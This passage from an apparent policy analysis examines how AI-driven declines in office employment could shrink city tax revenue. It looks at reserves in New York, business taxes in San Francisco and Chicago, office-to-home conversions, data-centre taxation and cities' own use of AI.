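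These results have held up well. The draft finds that home values and local revenue in the exposed places were not already falling in the 1980s. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, repeated the analysis with different samples and got similar results. They also found that governments saved much of the money by spending less on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and that the governments' cash and investments shrank. Residents may notice such cuts only years later, when a school roof leaks or the savings run out.

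By these estimates, a 1 percent fall in household income lowers home values by 3.7 percent and local revenue by 1.3 percent. In the AI Shockwave scenario, New York's wages end up about 7 percent below the baseline. If household incomes fell as much and the same ratios held, home values would be about 26 percent lower and local revenue about 9 percent lower. The evidence covers income losses of this size. Between 2000 and 2007, average household income fell by about 1.6 percent in the most exposed quarter of commuting zones and rose by nearly 8 percent in the least exposed quarter, a relative loss of about 9 percent.

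The ratios could still be wrong for New York in either direction. Its homes are scarce, and its taxes on income and profits respond faster than property tax. The import surge hit some places while the country was growing. If AI reduced office pay in many cities at once, states would lose revenue too and would have less to share with cities. New York State could hardly make up for the city's losses, because it depends heavily on taxes from the same bankers and lawyers.

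### Boston and Pittsburgh

Boston looked like a failing city in 1980. Its population had fallen to 563,000, from 758,000 in 1920, and three-quarters of its homes were worth less than they would have cost to build, according to *Reinventing Boston* (Glaeser, 2003). By Glaeser and Gyourko's reasoning, a city with so many cheap homes should have kept shrinking. Instead, its population had grown by 4.3 percent by 2000, and its median home price had risen more than fivefold, while the average city's rose about two and a half times. The population grew so little because Boston and its neighbours allowed little new housing.

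Glaeser attributes Boston's recovery to its workers' skills. Like Detroit, Boston was a cold manufacturing city, but it also had universities, an educated workforce and the remains of a finance industry that had grown up around shipping. When computers raised the demand for educated workers in the 1980s, Boston already had them. Across 147 colder metropolitan areas, population growth from 1980 to 2000 was 1.9 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of college graduates in 1980.

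Skilled residents seem to help a city most when it is in trouble. Skills predicted growth in New England and the Midwest but not in California or Arizona, according to a summary in NBER's *Education Level Drives City Growth*. The summary calls this support for the "reinvention hypothesis", the idea that skilled people help a city replace an industry it has lost.

Pittsburgh lost most of its steel jobs and rebuilt its economy around universities, hospitals and technology, but its budget took much longer to recover. Pennsylvania declared the city financially distressed in 2003, about 20 years after the mills closed, and supervised its finances until 2018. Taxes from the new employers could not quickly pay off debts and pensions from when Pittsburgh was a much larger city, and universities and hospitals are largely exempt from property tax.

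### Whether skills would help again

The cities hurt most by import competition and factory closures had relatively few graduates, and those that recovered did so through finance, technology, education and professional services. These industries are now among the most exposed to AI. Whether Boston's history is reassuring therefore depends on why a skilled workforce helped it recover.

Glaeser offers several possible reasons. Educated people may be better at starting businesses and adapting to change, in which case San Francisco and Boston are well placed to cope with AI. Or skilled workers may have happened to be in industries that grew. If so, their advantage could disappear when AI does the same work cheaply. The evidence from 1980 to 2000 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because demand for educated workers grew throughout those years.

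Boston's earlier history is a closer parallel. In the early nineteenth century the city grew rich on the skills of its sailors and shipowners. Steamships needed much less skill than sailing ships, so Boston lost this advantage. The nearby ports of Salem and New Bedford never really recovered. Boston did, but mainly by becoming a factory city that relied on Irish immigrants, railways and money its merchants had made in the China trade.

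When technology made Boston's main skill less valuable, the city recovered through its savings and through industries that hired large numbers of less-skilled workers. San Francisco has plenty of capital to invest in new industries, but its AI boom has so far created few jobs. Boston's change from port to factory city also took about 50 years, longer than any city's reserves would last.

People may also move differently this time. A skilled worker who left Detroit could find better pay in another city. If AI lowered pay for analysts and lawyers everywhere, they would gain less by moving, so large cities might keep more of them. But with lower incomes, they would find it harder to afford big-city housing. The Vital City essay puts the median home price in early 2026 at $750,000 in greater New York and $331,000 in Houston, and warns that Houston's low costs would attract more businesses and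 workers if AI greatly reduced the need for office staff.

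## What cities can do to protect their budgets

Reserves can cover a loss of revenue that lasts a few years, such as one after a stock market crash. A permanent loss, like Detroit's, requires new revenue or lower spending. Cities are trying new taxes on technology companies, turning offices into homes and using AI to run services more cheaply. Some counties are earning substantial revenue from data centres.

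### Saving in good years

The New York City Comptroller wants the city to hold reserves equal to 16 percent of a year's tax revenue, or $13.5 billion. The office based this target on New York's two recessions of the 2000s, adding up how far tax revenue fell below its trend each year. The cumulative shortfall averaged about 10 percent of a year's revenue after two years, which the office proposes as a minimum reserve, and about 16 percent by the time revenue had recovered. The Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, reached 17.2 percent using a different method.

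In mid-2026 the city expected to have $7.2 billion in reserves, or 8.5 percent. Only $2.0 billion of that was in the rainy-day fund. The rest was in a trust for retired employees' health care. The city has drawn on that trust in bad years, even though it has promised retirees over $100 billion in benefits that it has not funded. The credit rating agency S&P found that among the ten largest American cities, only Chicago had smaller reserves relative to its revenue.

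The table shows how long reserves of three sizes would last in the AI Shockwave scenario if the city used them to cover the whole gap in modelled taxes and added nothing to them. New York's voters approved the middle size, 12 percent, as a target in November 2026.

| Fiscal year | Revenue gap, $ billion | Left from $7.2 billion (held now) | Left from $10.1 billion (12%) | Left from $13.5 billion (16%) |
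|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 2028 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 2029 | 5.0 | 2.7 short | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 2030 | 4.5 | 4.5 short | 4.3 short | 0.9 short |

If AI shares crashed and then recovered, as in the AI Falls Flat scenario, the current reserves would last until about the middle of 2028, when the worst would be over. A permanent loss of revenue would eventually exhaust any reserve. If tax revenue settled 4.5 percent below its previous path, even a full 16 percent reserve would run out in about three and a half years. New York faces lasting budget gaps even without a shock. *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands* (Goldsmith 2026) cites official projections of gaps totalling more than $23 billion from fiscal 2028 to 2030.

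Saving is politically difficult even when the economy is growing. In February 2026, the mayor's budget plan proposed taking $980 million, half of the rainy-day fund, to close a budget gap. The city dropped that proposal and planned to use the health care trust instead. In March, three of the four agencies that rate the city's debt lowered their outlook to negative.

The Comptroller's office would make deposits follow a formula. Each year the city would save 20 percent of any growth in tax revenue above 3 percent, plus 40 percent of any growth in taxes other than property tax above their six-year average. Suppose total tax revenue of $84 billion grew by 6 percent, and the $44 billion from taxes other than property tax grew by 8 percent, against an average of 5 percent. The city would then save about $1.0 billion:

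0.20 × 0.03 × 84 + 0.40 × 0.03 × 44 = 1.03

At that pace it would need at least six years to reach the 16 percent target.

The measure that voters approved is weaker. NYC Votes' *2026 Ballot Proposals* (2026) explains that the city must publish a method for calculating deposits by May 2027. But the city can skip deposits in hard times, and the mayor and council must still approve each deposit in the budget. The measure passed with 72 percent of the vote in an unofficial count, according to The Riverdale Press' *NYC voters approve 5 ballot proposals aimed at city government efficiency* (2026).

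Critics disagreed about how strict the measure should be, according to the Commission on Government Efficiency's *Proposed Final Report* (2026). Some economists warned that strict rules could make money unavailable when residents most needed it, and noted that many states left reserves unspent even in the 2008 recession. The Citizens Budget Commission wanted tighter limits on withdrawals. The commission that drafted the measure responded by fixing the target and letting officials write the deposit formula.

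The economists' warning applies to the Comptroller's own proposal, which would allow withdrawals after two consecutive quarters of falling employment and suspend them once employment grew again. In the Shockwave scenario, private employment starts growing in 2029, but revenue is still $4.5 billion below the baseline in fiscal 2030. In the Job Replacement scenario, the revenue gap is widest after three years of job growth. The rule, if applied strictly, would stop withdrawals while the city still needed them, although the office describes the trigger as a guideline.

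New York may already be missing its best chance to save. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli said in November that the city had committed much of its extra revenue to new spending, according to *DiNapoli urges NYC to build reserves as budget improves* (2026).

### Taxing technology companies

A city that depends on offices or wages can reduce the risk by taxing other things too, but it usually needs its state's permission. Wisconsin allowed Milwaukee a sales tax only when the city was close to insolvency, and Massachusetts senators blocked even a small change to Boston's property tax. San Francisco, Seattle and Chicago have had more freedom.

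San Francisco taxes businesses on their gross receipts (sales before costs), which has made the city dependent on a few large companies. The five largest payers owed 7 percent of its business taxes in 2012 and 24 percent in 2022 (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Large payers can also challenge their bills. According to a paper by the public employees' union SEIU 1021, the city held back more than $400 million from fiscal 2022–23 for such disputes.

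Companies have also moved staff elsewhere. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026) followed information companies that filed city taxes in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025. The average share of their payroll in San Francisco fell from 44 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2025. The office lists higher taxes as a likely cause, along with remote work and the city's falling population.

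These moves mattered because the city used the location of payroll to decide how much of a company's sales to tax. In 2024 voters passed Proposition M, which gives more weight to where customers are:

taxable receipts = total receipts × (0.75 × s + 0.25 × p)

Here, s is the share of the company's sales made in San Francisco and p is the share of its payroll there. The Controller's Office gives the example of a technology company with $30 billion of sales, 0.1 percent of them in the city, and 40 percent of its payroll there. The company would have taxable receipts of about $3.0 billion, half what they would have been under the old equal weighting.

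A tax of this kind would hold up better than a wage tax if AI replaced office staff. A company that halved its workforce in every location would still have the same share of its payroll in San Francisco, so it would owe the same amount if its sales stayed the same. But nearly all of the example company's tax depends on its payroll share, so it could avoid almost all of it by moving its staff out of the city.

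In June 2026 San Francisco voted on Proposition D, a much higher surcharge on companies whose top executive earns more than 100 times as much as their median employee. Labour unions proposed it to help fill a $600 million deficit, and the Controller's Office expected it to raise $250 million to $300 million a year. One example company would have owed $28.1 million instead of $1.8 million. A national retailer with 1 percent of its payroll in the city could have avoided less than half of its bill by leaving, because it would have owed most of the tax on local sales.

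Opponents argued that the tax would drive out large employers and lead to layoffs, Local News Matters reported. The office's economic model estimated that the city would have an average of 944 fewer jobs over the 20 years, after counting the jobs that the extra city spending would support. That is a small share of the city's jobs, but the model did not account for the companies concerned already leaving. Supporters wanted the money to protect services from the mayor's cuts. Voters rejected the measure by 54 to 46 percent, according to Mission Local (2026).

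Seattle voters approved a 5 percent employer tax on pay above $1 million, so an employer owes $25,000 a year for someone who earns $1.5 million. *Major Cities Are Rethinking Who Pays as Fiscal Pressures Rise* (2026), a survey by the lobbying firm Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies, notes that the revenue goes to social housing. The tax therefore does little for the general budget, and it would probably raise less in a stock market crash, because people who earn that much often receive much of their pay in shares.

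To help close a gap of nearly $1.2 billion in its 2026 budget, Chicago raised its tax on software licences and cloud services and created a tax on social media companies based on their number of users in the city. The cloud tax could become a tax on AI, which many businesses rent over the internet. In the earlier example of a firm that replaces an analyst with AI costing $20,000 a year, a 10 percent tax on the AI would recover $2,000 of the $4,500 the city loses. The tax would also make AI more expensive in Chicago than in the suburbs, which gives firms a reason to move the work or dispute where they use the software.

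Narrow taxes can raise less than cities expect. Los Angeles introduced a tax on property sales above $5 million that was forecast to raise $600 million to $1.1 billion a year. By May 2026, about three years after it began, the tax had raised $1.2 billion in total, and researchers at UCLA associate it with a large drop in expensive sales. Many cities still fall back on property tax. Pittsburgh, for example, raised its rate by 20 percent for 2026.

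### Turning offices into homes

About 90,000 apartments are under construction in former American office buildings, almost four times as many as in 2022, according to a column in Knowledge at Wharton by a former president of the Philadelphia Fed. Washington, D.C., expects to turn 6.7 million square feet of offices into 8,400 homes. Falling office prices make such projects easier to finance. The federal government recently sold a 940,000-square-foot office building in the city for $25 per square foot to a buyer who plans to turn it into apartments.

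In cities that tax business property at a higher rate than homes, such as Boston, homes bring in less property tax than offices. Boston also gives developers who convert offices to homes a property tax discount of up to 75 percent for up to 29 years. The table applies Boston's fiscal 2026 rates, 2.696 percent for business property and 1.24 percent for homes, to a hypothetical building.

| | Assessed value | Tax per year |
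|---|---|---|
| Full office building | $50 million | $1.35 million |
| Same building after losing half its value | $25 million | $0.67 million |
| Converted to homes, with the discount | $60 million | $0.19 million |
| Converted to homes, after the discount ends | $60 million | $0.74 million |

For 29 years the city would collect less tax than it does from the half-empty office, and slightly more after that. Other property owners would pay most of the shortfall through higher tax rates.

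Supporters of the discount can reply that the office might lose much more of its value without conversion. In this example, the discounted homes would bring in as much tax as the office only if the office would otherwise be worth less than about $7 million. Conversions also remove surplus space, which supports the value of the remaining offices, and the new residents shop and eat downtown.

New York gives up more tax. The column in Knowledge at Wharton cites figures from the city's Comptroller showing that one project will cost over half a billion dollars in lost tax over 37 years and provide 338 affordable homes, or $1.6 million per affordable home. That may exaggerate the cost. If the total is a sum of equal yearly amounts, it is worth about $245 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent, or $720,000 per affordable home. The calculation also leaves out the value of any other homes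 in the building. New York can recover part of the money through its income tax, but only from residents who would otherwise have lived outside the city.

Converting offices to apartments can change a neighbourhood, but it takes time. In Dallas, the number of people living in the central business district grew from a few hundred in 2000 to about 15,000 more than two decades later, partly because of converted offices, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Denver is spending $570 million over 13 years to remake its downtown with housing, childcare centres and shops. These projects rely on tenants who can afford the rent, so a city that had replaced offices with apartments would still be exposed if AI lowered the pay of young professionals.

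### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are growing as demand for offices weakens. Some local governments tax the computers as well as the land and buildings. Loudoun County, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year this way. Washington, which has lost many of its office workers, gets none of that money. Data centres need large sites and a lot of electricity, so companies seldom build the biggest ones in the middle of a large city. Data centres also employ few people once they are running, and many states exempt their equipment from sales tax to attract them.

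Tax revenue from computers can fall quickly because computers lose value fast. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4 percent and values it at half its cost in the first year and a tenth in the fifth. Computers that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth unless the owner replaced them, which many owners might not do after a crash in AI investment.

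Supporters say taxing data centres lets a county charge homeowners less. But many voters opposed data centres in local ballot measures in November 2026. Common objections are higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

### Help from states and Washington

Cities that lose offices rarely gain data centres, so a state could collect the tax on data centres and share the revenue with those cities. The Knowledge at Wharton column makes a similar proposal for training. Its author and two colleagues want Congress to fund at least one institution in every state to prepare workers for AI, and require companies that build data centres to invest in training local people.

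The New York City Comptroller also wants a national tax on the companies that profit most from AI. The office says that if many New Yorkers lost their jobs at once, the city might need to add to their unemployment benefits or pay for retraining, and that it could not afford either now. The columnist expects little help from Washington because the federal budget is also under pressure.

State aid usually comes with conditions. Wisconsin, for example, told Milwaukee how to spend much of its new money. A city that expects a rescue also has less reason to save. Supporters of aid can answer that states caused part of the problem by limiting what cities may tax.

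### Using AI to run the city

A city could also use AI to lower its own costs. An essay in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could save 35 percent of governments' labour costs. For a city that spends half its budget on staff, that would be 17.5 percent of all spending. But much of a city's payroll goes to police officers, firefighters and teachers, and according to the essay, AI is likely to help them more than replace them. If office staff make up a fifth of the payroll and AI saves 35 percent of their cost, the same city would save 3.5 percent of its budget.

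The measured results so far are mostly time savings. Honolulu cut its backlog of building permits by 70 percent and waiting times by a third, according to the essay, and Denver halved the time for some reviews. Faster permits can bring in tax sooner. A $100 million apartment building that opens four months earlier pays about $400,000 more in property tax at Boston's residential rate. But a city saves on salaries only if it employs fewer people or avoids hiring more, and it would still owe the pensions that departing staff had earned, as Detroit did.

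Public employees' unions want a say in these decisions. The largest, AFSCME, wants to bargain over AI at every stage, from design to monitoring. Democrats in Washington State's senate proposed a bill that would require bargaining when AI affects pay or hours. The essay calls this a union veto. Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, thinks cities can reach a deal with their unions and deliver better services at lower cost, avoiding the usual choice between higher taxes and cuts. New York has set up a committee with its unions to modernise the civil service.

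Most cities have barely started adopting AI. Rice (2026) reports in *Local Economies in Motion* that 96 percent of mayors are interested in using it, but only 10 percent have assigned staff to it and 9 percent of local governments have a formal AI policy. If a city replaced many of its office staff with AI, the layoffs could come just as private employers were cutting similar jobs.
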